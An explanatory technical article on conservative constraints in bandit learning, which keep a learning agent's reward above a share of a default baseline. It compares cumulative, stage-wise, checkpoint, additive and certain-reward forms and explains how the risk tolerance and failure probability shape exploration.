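# Conservative constraints in sequential decision-making: keeping a learning agent at least as good as a default baseline

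## What does it mean to explore without falling below a baseline?

A conservative constraint is a safety requirement for systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system may try new actions as long as its total reward stays above a set share of what a known default, the baseline, would have earned over the same time. The idea belongs to the theory of sequential decision-making, which deals with series of choices where the result of each can inform the next. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues explain the constraint through a fictional company, Zonlex.

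Zonlex earns a small reward for every click on its website's landing page. Its best engineers have refined the page over the years, but the manager suspects that some alternative would bring in significantly more. The company needs cash for its daily operations and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Learning algorithms could find the better page, but they experiment most at the start, when they have the least data, so the early trials are the most expensive. The algorithm will never be good without exploration, but exploration may cost more than the company can afford.

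Internet companies usually handle this with an A/B test, which shows the alternatives to a small part of the traffic for a while. If Zonlex diverts only 10% of its visitors, it cannot lose more than 10% of its revenue. But when the best two pages earn nearly the same, it takes a very long time to tell them apart, and a company that stops the test early gives up part of the possible improvement. Designers of dialogue systems and educational games face the same difficulty, because they fear that a poor way of interacting with users will do more harm than good. So do factories, where departing far from established practice looks too dangerous.

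### The bandit problem

The example can be modeled as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a reward, a number that is partly random. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked, and its choice does not affect the later rewards of any arm. For Zonlex, each candidate page is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the revenue from clicks is the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. In a bandit problem, the policy determines the next choice from past choices and rewards.

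Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with five arms: a default with an average reward of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6, and three worse ones at 0.4. The arms could be five versions of a web page. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not playing the best arm from the start. Showing the default page to 10,000 visitors loses 0.1 per visitor compared with the best page, for a regret of 1,000. Showing them one of the weak pages gives a regret of 2,000. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner is failing to learn, so a company that never experiments fails by this measure even if its revenue is secure. Good algorithms keep regret growing at roughly the square root of the number of rounds, or slower.

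A learner can only estimate each arm's average reward. Confidence bounds are the lower and upper ends of a range that contains the true average with high probability. Suppose a weak page has earned 0.4 on average over its first 100 visitors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives a 95% range of about 0.26 to 0.54. The page could therefore still be better than the default, which averages 0.5. If the page's average stays at 0.4, the learner cannot confidently conclude that it is worse than the default until about 185 visitors, when the upper end falls to 0.5.

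The best-known rule for using these ranges is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which plays the arm with the highest upper bound in every round. An arm's upper bound can be high because the arm gives high rewards or because the learner has hardly tried it. In the second case, playing the arm provides information and lowers the bound if the rewards turn out to be low. This optimism about rarely tried arms keeps regret low in the long run, but it also makes the learner play untested arms right away.

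In the five-page example, a UCB learner that already knew the value of the default would begin by spreading its visitors almost evenly over the four alternatives. Their average is 0.45, or 90% of the default, so Zonlex would lose 10%, which is the most it can lose. This case is fortunate because one of the four pages is good. If all four were weak, revenue would drop by 20%, and ruling them all out would take about 740 visitors using the 95% ranges above. UCB would need more visitors in practice because its ranges are wider, since they must hold in every round at once. The manager cannot know beforehand which case applies.

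### What the constraint demands and what the default supplies

For Zonlex, the conservative constraint requires the learner's total reward after every round to be at least 90% of what the default page would have earned from the same number of visitors. If the default earns 0.5 per visitor, the learner must have earned at least 45 after 100 visitors and 450 after 1,000. Because the learner works from random data, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

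It matters that the constraint applies after every round. An algorithm that loses 30% in the first months and makes up for it by the end of the year would meet an annual target, but Zonlex might have run out of cash in the meantime. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, imagine a manager who lets a learning algorithm handle part of the traffic and shuts it down once the losses pass a threshold. Even an algorithm that is certain to overtake the company's current strategy eventually is of no use if the manager ends the trial before it does.

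The requirement is practical because a default already exists. Zonlex has shown its current page to a great many visitors and knows what it earns, so it can compute the required total in advance. The learner can also return to the old page at any time without risking a worse position, because each round on it earns 100% of the baseline and the constraint requires only 90%. Wu and colleagues therefore first assume that the learner knows the default's average reward, which they consider reasonable for an action with a long record. They later show that the learner can also estimate this average along the way with little extra loss.

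However, long experience with the default does not replace exploration. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that data a company collected under its current strategy may describe that strategy well but cover only a small part of what there is to know about the alternatives. Even if Zonlex knows its current page's earnings to the third decimal, it may know nothing about a page that no visitor has seen.

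Another practical advantage of the constraint is that nobody has to define harm. It uses the reward the learner is already trying to increase, and takes the present level of that reward as its standard. The main limitation of this approach is that it allows harm the reward doesn't measure. A new page that earns more clicks by misleading visitors satisfies the constraint because it raises the total, and a baseline that is already harmful remains acceptable.

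### Loss limits and forbidden actions

When the reward does not include a harm, designers often measure that harm separately and cap it with a loss limit. In reinforcement learning, the wider field in which an agent's actions also change the situations it meets later, the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes this framework as adding one or more cost functions to the reward, each with its own limit. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits.

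OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for research on this problem, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the car earns enough per trip, it may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. Under a loss limit, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate before training, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

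Unlike a conservative constraint, a cost limit does not depend on how well any existing policy performs. Someone has to decide which cost to count and how much of it to accept. Zonlex could cap complaints at two per thousand visitors whether its current page draws one complaint or five. Such a rule can be difficult to specify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses cases where neither the cost function nor the threshold is given, so the system has to learn both. A conservative constraint avoids this work but cannot protect anything the reward leaves out, so a company that cares about both revenue and complaints needs both kinds of requirement.

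Designers can also forbid certain actions outright. The most developed version of this approach is the shield, a component that stands between the agent and its environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before learning begins, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The shield then either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Their driving rules include staying in the correct lane, never running a red light and never exceeding the speed limit. The shield needs the model because a forbidden outcome can become unavoidable well before it occurs. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge.

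More recent shields work with probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that lets a user block, for example, every action with more than a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The program calculates this risk for each action in each state and removes the actions that exceed the limit. The user must still supply a model of the environment, which can take considerable effort. A bandit learner has no such model. Zonlex cannot forbid the bad pages in advance, because the purpose of its exploration is to find out which pages are bad.

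The requirements also differ in that a shield blocks a risky action every time, while a loss limit or a conservative constraint allows it occasionally. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on shielding without a known model, gives a small example with a cost limit of 0.5 in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action half the time. A learner behind a classic shield could never learn this policy because the shield would always block that action. Similarly, a conservative constraint allows Zonlex to show a weak page to some visitors, provided the total still meets the constraint after the loss.

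This tolerance makes sense for a web page, where tomorrow's clicks can make up for today's, but not for a robot helicopter, because no later reward undoes a crash. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, describes how engineers protect the helicopter with a fixed collision-avoidance routine that takes over whenever it flies too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. According to the paper, probably no one could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid. Researchers have not settled on one formulation for all these cases. In 2019, OpenAI noted the lack of consensus and argued that separate cost functions were the most sensible choice.

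### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind the conservative constraint predates its use for safety. It comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of online learning in which a learner divides its trust among several experts and sees how well each of them did after every round. The learner usually aims for low regret relative to the best expert. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, proved guarantees for learners that start with unequal weights on the experts and so can favour one from the beginning.

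*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) showed why such favouritism might be worth having. Suppose one expert gains 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another gains 0, 1, 0, 1. Over an even number of rounds, both earn the same total, and so does a learner that always weights them equally. Standard algorithms do worse because they shift weight to the expert that has just gained, right before the other one gains. Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is on the order of 100. Even-Dar and colleagues built algorithms that stay close to the best expert and have what they called a "safety net": they never fall more than a constant amount behind a fixed weighting of the experts, however long the run.

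Protecting the default adds little regret when the learner sees every expert's result, including those of experts it didn't follow. A bandit learner has to play an arm to learn about it, and *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows how much regret the protection then adds. The paper is motivated by a company that explores new strategies but wants especially small regret if its existing one turns out to be nearly optimal. Lattimore proved that if an algorithm keeps its worst-case regret relative to one arm below B, its worst-case regret relative to some other arm is at least on the order of nK/B, where n is the number of rounds and K the number of arms. With 10,000 rounds and five arms, and ignoring constant factors, a learner that treats all arms equally risks a regret of about 224 relative to each. Limiting the regret relative to the default to 10 raises the figure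 for some other arm to about 5,000.

A conservative constraint is much less strict than this, because the permitted loss grows with time. If the learner may lose 10% of a default that earns 0.5 per round, it may fall behind by 0.05 per round, or 500 after 10,000 rounds. For a permitted loss of 500, Lattimore's formula gives about 100, which is less than the 224 that an even-handed learner risks anyway. The constraint is hard to meet early on, because the permitted loss after ten rounds is only 0.5. Lattimore's algorithms, which he designed for a fixed number of rounds, explore too much in this phase to stay within it.

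Wu, Lattimore and colleagues closed this gap in February 2016 with the first bandit formulation in which the requirement holds in every round. They noted that research on safe reinforcement learning had already used reward constraints to restrict which policies an agent may end up with, but that to their knowledge nobody in that field had considered maintaining such constraints during learning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June of the same year and listed safe exploration as one of five problems, calling it arguably the most studied of them. The paper observed that common exploration methods act at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, and do nothing to avoid dangerous ones. It suggested, among other remedies, learning a baseline policy from expert demonstrations and limiting how far exploration may depart from it. That remedy restricts the agent's behavior,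 whereas the constraint of Wu and colleagues restricts only how much reward the agent loses, so a learner may act very differently from the default as long as its total reward stays within that limit.

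## How is the requirement written as a formula?

The conservative constraint compares two running totals: what the learner has earned and what the baseline would have earned in the same time. Wu and colleagues count both in mean rewards, where an arm's mean is the average it would pay over very many rounds. Let μ₀ be the baseline's mean, mₛ the mean of the arm the learner picks in round s, and α the risk tolerance, which is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. The cumulative constraint is

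m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀, for every round t.

The left side is the learner's total after t rounds, and the right side is the total it needs by then. The budget is the difference between the two:

Zₜ = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ) − (1 − α) t μ₀.

The learner meets the constraint as long as the budget never drops below zero. With a baseline mean of 0.5 and a risk tolerance of 0.1, the required total rises by 0.45 per round, so each round on the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. Among Zonlex's alternative pages, the good one (mean 0.6) adds 0.15 and each weak one (mean 0.4) subtracts 0.05. One visitor to the default page therefore offsets one visitor to a weak page. An arm with zero reward would subtract 0.45, which takes nine baseline rounds to build up.

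A company's current strategy may earn more from some visitors than from others. Kazerouni and colleagues allow for this by replacing tμ₀ with the sum of the baseline's mean rewards over the rounds so far. If the baseline would earn 0.8 from a returning visitor and 0.2 from a new one, the required total rises by 0.72 for the returning visitor and by 0.18 for the new one.

### Twenty rounds in two orders

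Suppose a learner plays 18 rounds on the baseline and two on an arm with a mean of 0. Its final total is exactly the required 20 × 0.45 = 9, regardless of the order of the rounds. The budget before the final round depends on when the learner plays that arm.

| Budget after round | 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rounds first | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
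| Bad rounds first | −0.45 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |

If the baseline rounds come first, the learner accumulates a surplus of 0.9 and then uses it up, so it meets the cumulative constraint in every round. If the bad rounds come first, the learner breaks the constraint in rounds 1 to 19 and meets it only in round 20.

### Every round, some rounds or only the last

A last-round constraint requires only that the budget is not negative at the end of the run, so both orders satisfy it. Lattimore's limit on regret relative to one favoured arm is an early constraint of a similar form, since it also applies after a fixed number of rounds. Wu and colleagues proved that dropping the checks in earlier rounds improves the best possible worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, however, a learner without those checks had a significant advantage because it could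 explore early.

Many managers would review the results every few days, which is between the two extremes. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, apply the constraint only at checkpoints a fixed number of rounds apart. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall short as long as playing the baseline until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall. With a checkpoint every 20 rounds, it could begin with the two bad rounds, because the remaining 18 baseline rounds would make up the missing 0.9, but it could not add a third. With a checkpoint every ten rounds, it could have one bad round in each ten.

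To use this leeway, the learner must know something about the schedule. If it knows only the shortest possible gap between checks, it can plan for that gap. If the manager may check at any moment, the learner must still meet the constraint in every round.

### The running total or each action

Under a cumulative constraint, earlier gains can pay for a bad choice now. This suits a company that cares about its revenue, but the person who receives the bad choice gets nothing from those gains. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, introduced a stage-wise constraint for such cases. In each round, the mean reward of the chosen action must reach a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the threshold lies a fixed amount below the baseline's mean. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, express the threshold as a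 share of the baseline:

mₜ ≥ (1 − α) μ₀, for every round t.

In the 20-round example, every action must have a mean of at least 0.45. Both orders break this constraint twice, because an action with a mean of 0 violates it in any round. Zonlex's weak pages, with a mean of 0.4, also violate it, no matter how much the company has already earned. A learner under this constraint therefore needs a safe way to try something unknown. The algorithms in both papers mix a little of a new action into one already known to be safe. This is possible with a mixture of treatments but not with two separate web pages.

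Both papers give clinical trials as an example. The constraint limits the average effect of a treatment, so a patient may still react badly to a treatment that works well on average. Moradipari and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that experiments under the constraint do not harm any single patient's health.

A learner that meets the stage-wise constraint in every round also meets the cumulative one, because the inequalities for the individual rounds add up to the inequality for the total. The failure probabilities add up as well. If each of 20 rounds may fail with probability 5%, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 100%, whereas 0.25% per round keeps it within 5%. Khezeli and Bitar prove that the stage-wise constraint implies the cumulative one if the failure probabilities of all rounds sum to at most δ. The converse does not hold, although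 they call the cumulative constraint a special case of theirs. The order with the baseline rounds first meets the cumulative constraint but breaks the stage-wise one.

### Expected or received reward

A company's bank balance depends on actual payments, which can differ from the means. Wu and colleagues first write the constraint in received rewards, requiring the learner's total to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds. For arms with random rewards, they then switch to means so that the guarantee reflects the risk in the learner's choices, not chance variation in individual rewards.

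This luck matters most at the start. Suppose half of all visitors to the default page click, and each click pays 1. After 20 visitors the expected total is 10 and the required total is 9, but there is a 25% chance of eight clicks or fewer, so Zonlex could miss the target without trying any new pages. After 10,000 visitors the expected total is 5,000 and the required total is 4,500. The typical random deviation is only about 50, so luck alone would almost never cause a shortfall. On a busy website, the two versions soon become nearly equivalent.

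### With high probability, on average or with certainty

Even a total of mean rewards is partly random, because the learner chooses arms based on random results. A lucky streak can make a weak page look good, so the learner shows it too often. Wu and colleagues therefore require the cumulative constraint to hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

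They also give a version that holds on average, which requires the learner's total reward, averaged over many repetitions of the whole run, to be at least (1 − α) t μ₀ after every round. Mean and received rewards give the same constraint in this version because the random variation in rewards averages out. However, this version can allow very bad runs. For example, a learner could play the baseline throughout nine runs out of ten and an arm with a mean of 0 throughout the tenth. It would keep 90% of the baseline's reward on average, but the company would earn nothing in the tenth run. The high-probability version with δ = 5% excludes this learner.

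A learner can meet the average version by meeting the high-probability version with a stricter risk tolerance. Under Wu and colleagues' conversion, a learner running for 20 rounds sets δ to 5% and lowers α from 0.1 to about 0.053. It then keeps at least 94.7% of the baseline's reward with probability 95%, so it averages at least 90% even if it earns nothing in the other 5% of runs.

Some organisations cannot accept any chance of failure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives the examples of a start-up that must earn enough to cover its debt and an asset manager that has promised a minimum return. The paper's constraint applies to received reward and holds with certainty if the baseline gives a known, constant reward, as a bank deposit does, and the other arms never give a negative reward.

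Before each trial of another arm, the learner checks whether its total would still be high enough if the trial gave no reward. If the baseline's reward is always 0.5 and α is 0.1, the learner can first try another arm in round 10. If that trial gives no reward, it can try again in round 20. If the second trial also gives no reward, the learner's total comes from 18 baseline rounds and is 9, exactly the minimum required. Wu and colleagues had already used this check in 2016, under the same two conditions, for a setting in which an adversary chooses the other arms' rewards.

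Du and colleagues also allow the baseline's reward to vary within a known range above zero. This works if the agent is compared with what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds. If the baseline's reward is between 0.4 and 0.6, each baseline round adds at least 0.04 to the budget and each trial uses at most 0.54, so fourteen baseline rounds are always enough for one trial.

If the required total is a fixed number, a noisy baseline can make it impossible to guarantee that the requirement is met. When the default page earns a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, a first visitor who doesn't click leaves Zonlex with 0, below the required 0.45. No learning algorithm can prevent this if every other page is just as uncertain.

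Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, prove the same point for a learner that starts with some capital, wins or loses 1 in each round and must stop when the capital is gone. If it starts with 5 and its best arm wins 60% of the time, it has at least a 0.4⁵ (about 1%) chance of losing the first five rounds, whichever arms it picks. More capital lowers the risk of ruin, but the risk disappears only if the learner starts with more than it could lose in the whole run. Riou and colleagues note that conservative bandits avoid the problem by assuming a safe arm, which most of the applications they have in mind, such as drug trials, lack.

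### A share of the baseline or a fixed amount

A constraint that sets the permitted loss as a share of the baseline depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose Zonlex also counts advertising income of 0.5 per visitor, which is the same for every page. The default page's mean rises from 0.5 to 1, so the permitted loss doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 per visitor, although the differences between pages stay the same. A weak page, now at 0.9, would pass the stage-wise constraint. The formula does not work with a negative baseline, because 90% of −0.5 is −0.45, which is more than the baseline itself earns.

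An additive constraint avoids this by limiting the shortfall to a fixed amount C:

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ t μ₀ − C.

With C = 1, both orders in the 20-round example satisfy the additive constraint in every round, since neither ever falls more than 1 behind the baseline. A 10% share permits a shortfall that grows with time and reaches 1 at round 20, so the additive constraint is more lenient before round 20 and stricter afterwards.

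Even-Dar and colleagues use an additive constraint for learners that see the result of every action. Lattimore showed that such a constraint is much more harmful to performance for a bandit learner. When the baseline is a single arm, the worst-case regret relative to the other arms grows in proportion to time.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found a way around this for baselines that choose at random among all the actions, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Following such a baseline provides information about every action. Their algorithm keeps the expected shortfall to at most 1, while its regret relative to the best action grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The guarantee weakens as the baseline's least likely action becomes rarer, and it disappears if there is any action the baseline never plays.

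Recent work lets the permitted shortfall grow very slowly in exchange for other advantages. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) lets it grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The learner sees every result and need not know in advance how long the run will be. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) covers a learner that picks combinations, such as the links of a route through a network, and sees only the results of the parts it picked. The shortfall then grows with the logarithm itself, provided that the baseline uses every part at least occasionally. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, the logarithm grows by half, while the loss that a 10% share permits grows a hundredfold. Both guarantees hold on average after any given number of rounds, so they do not limit the loss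 in a single unlucky run.

The main forms and their origins are:

| Form | Requirement | Protects against | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Total of mean rewards at least (1 − α) t μ₀ in every round, with high probability | Heavy losses from poor choices at any point in the run | Wu and colleagues; Kazerouni and colleagues for a changing baseline |
| Last-round | The same total, checked only at the end | A poor final result | Lattimore, as a limit on expected regret relative to one arm |
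| Checkpoint | The same total, checked at set intervals | A poor result at a scheduled review | Garcelon and colleagues |
| Stage-wise | Mean reward of each action above a threshold, with high probability | Giving any one user or patient an option that is poor on average | Khezeli and Bitar; Moradipari and colleagues for a share of the baseline |
| On average | Cumulative constraint on the average over many runs | Heavy losses across many runs, but not in each one | Wu and colleagues |
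| Received reward | Total of actual payments high enough in every round, with certainty | Any shortfall, including one caused by bad luck | Wu and colleagues for rewards set by an adversary; Du and colleagues for random rewards |
| Additive | Expected shortfall below a fixed amount | Losses that keep growing with the length of the run | Even-Dar and colleagues when the learner sees every result; Müller and colleagues for bandits whose baseline plays every action |

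## What do the risk tolerance and the failure probability control?

The high-probability version of the cumulative constraint requires choosing two numbers before the learner runs. The risk tolerance α limits how much the learner may lose, and the failure probability δ limits how often this guarantee may fail. If 1,000 companies each run the same algorithm with δ = 5%, on average at most 50 of them will ever drop below their required total.

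Neither α nor δ is the probability that a given action does harm. Suppose Zonlex already knows that one of its pages is weak and still shows it to every second visitor. At α = 0.1, each visitor who sees the default page offsets one who sees the weak page, so the constraint holds with certainty even though half of all visitors get the worse page. δ also does not limit the size of a failure. One of the 50 unlucky companies may miss its required total by a few cents, while another may lose most of its revenue.

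Notation varies from paper to paper. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021), α is the share the learner must keep, so α = 0.9 means a risk tolerance of 0.1. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, call α the "conservative level", although a higher level makes the learner less conservative. Some later methods use α for a loss limit.

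### How the risk tolerance sets the pace

Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget. An untested arm might earn nothing, and a trial of it would then use up (1 − α)μ₀. After k baseline rounds and one such trial, the learner has earned kμ₀ and needs (1 − α)(k + 1)μ₀. It meets the constraint if

k ≥ (1 − α)(k + 1), which is the same as k + 1 ≥ 1/α.

The trial takes place in round k + 1, so it can happen no earlier than round 1/α, rounded up to a whole number. This is round 10 at α = 0.1 and round 100 at α = 0.01. The baseline's mean cancels out, so the wait is the same whether a page earns a cent or a dollar per visitor.

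If the trials never earn anything, they can take up at most a share α of all rounds. At α = 0.1, this is the 10% of traffic that Zonlex would risk in an A/B test. The constraint allows more trials once the learner has evidence that an alternative earns something. The table shows the loss from a known weak page at different risk tolerances.

| Risk tolerance α | Required average per visitor | Budget gained per default visitor | Earliest trial of an untested page | Default visitors needed per weak-page visitor |
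|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.100 | Round 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.050 | Round 10 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.025 | Round 20 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.005 | Round 100 | 19 |

A lower α slows exploration because each default visitor adds less to the budget and each weak-page visitor uses more of it. At α = 0.2, even the weak pages reach the required average, and the learner limits exploration only because it doesn't yet have enough data to establish this.

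### Risk tolerances at or near zero

At α = 0, the learner must never fall behind the baseline. Playing the baseline then adds nothing to the budget, no matter how many rounds the learner plays it. Playing an arm that beats the baseline would build up a budget, but the learner cannot identify such an arm without trying it first, so untested arms stay untested forever. Khezeli and Bitar face the same limit under their stage-wise constraint and require the threshold to be strictly below the baseline's reward. They describe the difference as an exploration budget for each round.

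The learner can avoid this only if it gets information about the alternatives another way. It may see the results of actions it didn't take, or the baseline may occasionally play each action, as in the work of Müller and colleagues. Past data can also help if they cover the alternatives.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows the user two items in each round and sees only which one the user prefers. Its constraint counts only the better item of each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline's item is safe. The learner could therefore keep testing new items even at α = 0 by pairing them with the baseline's item. This protection is weaker, however, because the user may still see one very poor item in every round.

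A risk tolerance slightly above zero can be almost as restrictive as zero. Over n rounds, the baseline adds at most nαμ₀ to the exploration budget. If α is 1/n, this equals μ₀, however long the run is. With 10,000 rounds and α = 0.0001, Zonlex could lose 0.5 in total, and it could not try a page that might earn nothing until the last visitor. Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard" when α is of order 1/n, because the whole budget is then a constant.

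A constant budget is too small because the smaller a difference is, the more the learner may lose while detecting it. Suppose an alternative is either better or worse than the baseline by a small amount ε. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² trials to find out which. If the alternative is worse, the learner loses ε per trial, or about 1/ε in total. A learner that may lose only B in total therefore cannot detect differences much smaller than 1/B. If the alternative is better by about 1/B, the learner misses a gain of about n/B over n rounds.

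Lattimore's lower bound reflects this trade-off. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a baseline that always plays the same arm. If the learner's expected loss relative to the baseline is at most B, and B is less than √n/30, then in some case its regret over n rounds is at least n/(330B). With B = 1, this bound is about 3,000 over a million rounds and 30,000 over ten million. A manager who keeps the same cap on total loss as runs get longer is in effect choosing an α of order 1/n, and gives up most of the benefit of learning.

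### Where zero lies on the reward scale

The risk tolerance α is a percentage of the default's mean reward, so it is meaningful only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero. As with the advertising income, adding the same amount to every reward loosens the constraint. If Zonlex adds 1, the default's mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the permitted shortfall at α = 0.1 rises from 0.05 to 0.15 per visitor. Zonlex would have to lower α to about 0.033 to keep the permitted shortfall at 0.05.

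The shift also shortens the waiting time, even though the pages themselves haven't changed. The 1/α rule assumes that the worst possible reward is 0, but after the shift it is 1. The required average is 1.35, so the worst trial falls only 0.35 short, and three visitors shown the default page build up a surplus of 0.45. The learner can therefore test an unknown page in round 4 instead of round 10.

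The loss that α permits depends on whether reward is measured as revenue or profit. Suppose each visitor brings in 0.5 and costs Zonlex 0.45 to serve, leaving a profit of 0.05. Applied to revenue, an α of 10% would permit a loss of 0.05 per visitor, which is the entire profit. Applied to profit, the same α would permit a loss of only 0.005 per visitor, or 1% of revenue. The company therefore has to decide which quantity it is protecting before it chooses α, and a reward of zero should mean that none of this quantity is left. The baseline must also earn more than zero. Kazerouni and colleagues assume a positive lower limit on its reward in every round, since a baseline that earns nothing would not add to the budget.

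Some scales have no natural zero. For example, when users only compare items, their answers show how much better one item is than another but not how good either is. Deb and colleagues therefore score each item by its probability of beating the best item available. The best item scores 0.5, and an item that never wins scores 0. In their model, an item whose utility is 1 below the best scores about 0.27. If that item is the baseline and α is 0.1, the learner's average score must be at least about 0.24. Adding a constant to every item's utility doesn't change these figures.

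A fixed allowance is often clearer than a share of the baseline's reward, especially when the baseline earns close to zero, when rewards can be negative, or when the limit is a sum of money. The allowance can apply to each round or to the whole run. If the default earns 0.5 per visitor, an allowance of 0.05 per visitor permits the same loss as α = 0.1. An allowance for the whole run has the difficulty of constant budgets.

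Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, combines a share with a fixed reserve R₀:

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀ − R₀, for every round t.

The reserve lets the learner explore before the baseline has built up any budget. At α = 0.1, a reserve of 0.45 would allow Zonlex to try one unknown page on its very first visitor, and a reserve of 4.5 would cover ten such trials in a row. Cheng points out that a reserve permits a larger loss but adds no statistical confidence. It therefore cannot replace a lower δ.

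### What a lower failure probability costs

A lower failure probability δ widens the learner's confidence ranges, so the learner takes longer to establish that a new page is good enough. The extra time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 visitors are enough to estimate a page's mean to within 0.1 at δ = 5%, about 380 at δ = 0.1%, and about 725 at δ = one in a million. Dividing δ by 50, from 5% to 0.1%, roughly doubles the number of visitors, whereas dividing the risk tolerance α by 50, from 0.1 to 0.002, delays the first trial from round 10 to round 500.

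These figures are for a single range at a single time. Ranges that must hold in every round are already wider, so lowering δ widens them by a smaller percentage. In the simplest version that Wu and colleagues give, the width after s trials of an arm is proportional to the square root of ln(Ks³/δ)/s, where K is the number of arms. With four arms and 100 trials of the arm in question, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% makes the range only 16% wider.

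δ cannot be zero, however, because the logarithm would be infinite. The ranges would then cover the whole reward scale, and the learner would have to count every trial as if it had earned nothing. It could never spend more than a share α of its rounds on alternatives, even on an excellent one. Du and colleagues avoid this by counting the rewards the learner has received, which it knows exactly.

Du and colleagues describe δ = 1/n as the convention in the bandit literature, and Wu and colleagues used it in their simulations. With n = 10,000 rounds, it gives δ = 0.01%. The convention comes from calculations of average regret. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, a failed run can have a regret of at most n, so failures add at most δn = 1 to the average. This is convenient for a proof but doesn't account for how much a failure would harm the company. For a run of only 20 rounds, the convention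 gives δ = 5%, which may be far too high for a medical trial.

When the length of a run is unknown, the learner can divide δ over time. One of Deb and colleagues' algorithms works in blocks, each twice as long as the one before. It assigns half of δ to the first block, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These shares add up to δ, so the whole run fails with probability at most δ, even if it never ends.

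In practice, failures are often much rarer than δ allows. A range that misses the true mean does no harm if the mean lies above the range. Cheng simulated 36 settings 256 times each, with α and δ both at 0.05, and no constrained learner broke the constraint. In one setting, a learner without the constraint broke it in 16.4% of the runs. But 256 runs of a setting without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1.16%. Confirming a δ of 0.1% in this way would take about 3,000 runs, so a company that runs its experiment once has to rely on the proof.

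The proof covers only ranges as wide as the theory requires, but researchers often narrow them to speed up learning. In one experiment, Deb and colleagues multiplied the theoretical width by 0.05. The constraint required the learner's total to be at least 95% of the baseline's, and the total, averaged over 50 runs, never fell below 99%. They acknowledge that the theorem no longer guarantees this safety when the ranges are narrowed.

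### From high probability to an average

The stricter risk tolerance that Wu and colleagues use for a guarantee on average, α′, follows from a short calculation. It assumes that rewards are never negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner keeps at least (1 − α′)tμ₀ after t rounds. In the remaining runs it earns at least zero. The average total is therefore at least

(1 − δ)(1 − α′) t μ₀.

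For this to equal the required (1 − α)tμ₀, the learner needs 1 − α′ = (1 − α)/(1 − δ), which gives

α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ).

If α is 0.1 and δ is 1%, then α′ is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. The learner keeps 90.9% of the baseline's reward in at least 99% of runs, so it averages at least 90% across all runs. The earliest trial of an unknown page moves from round 10 to round 11, or to round 19 if δ is 5%. If δ equals α, then α′ is zero and the learner can't explore, because the failed runs alone could use up the permitted average loss.

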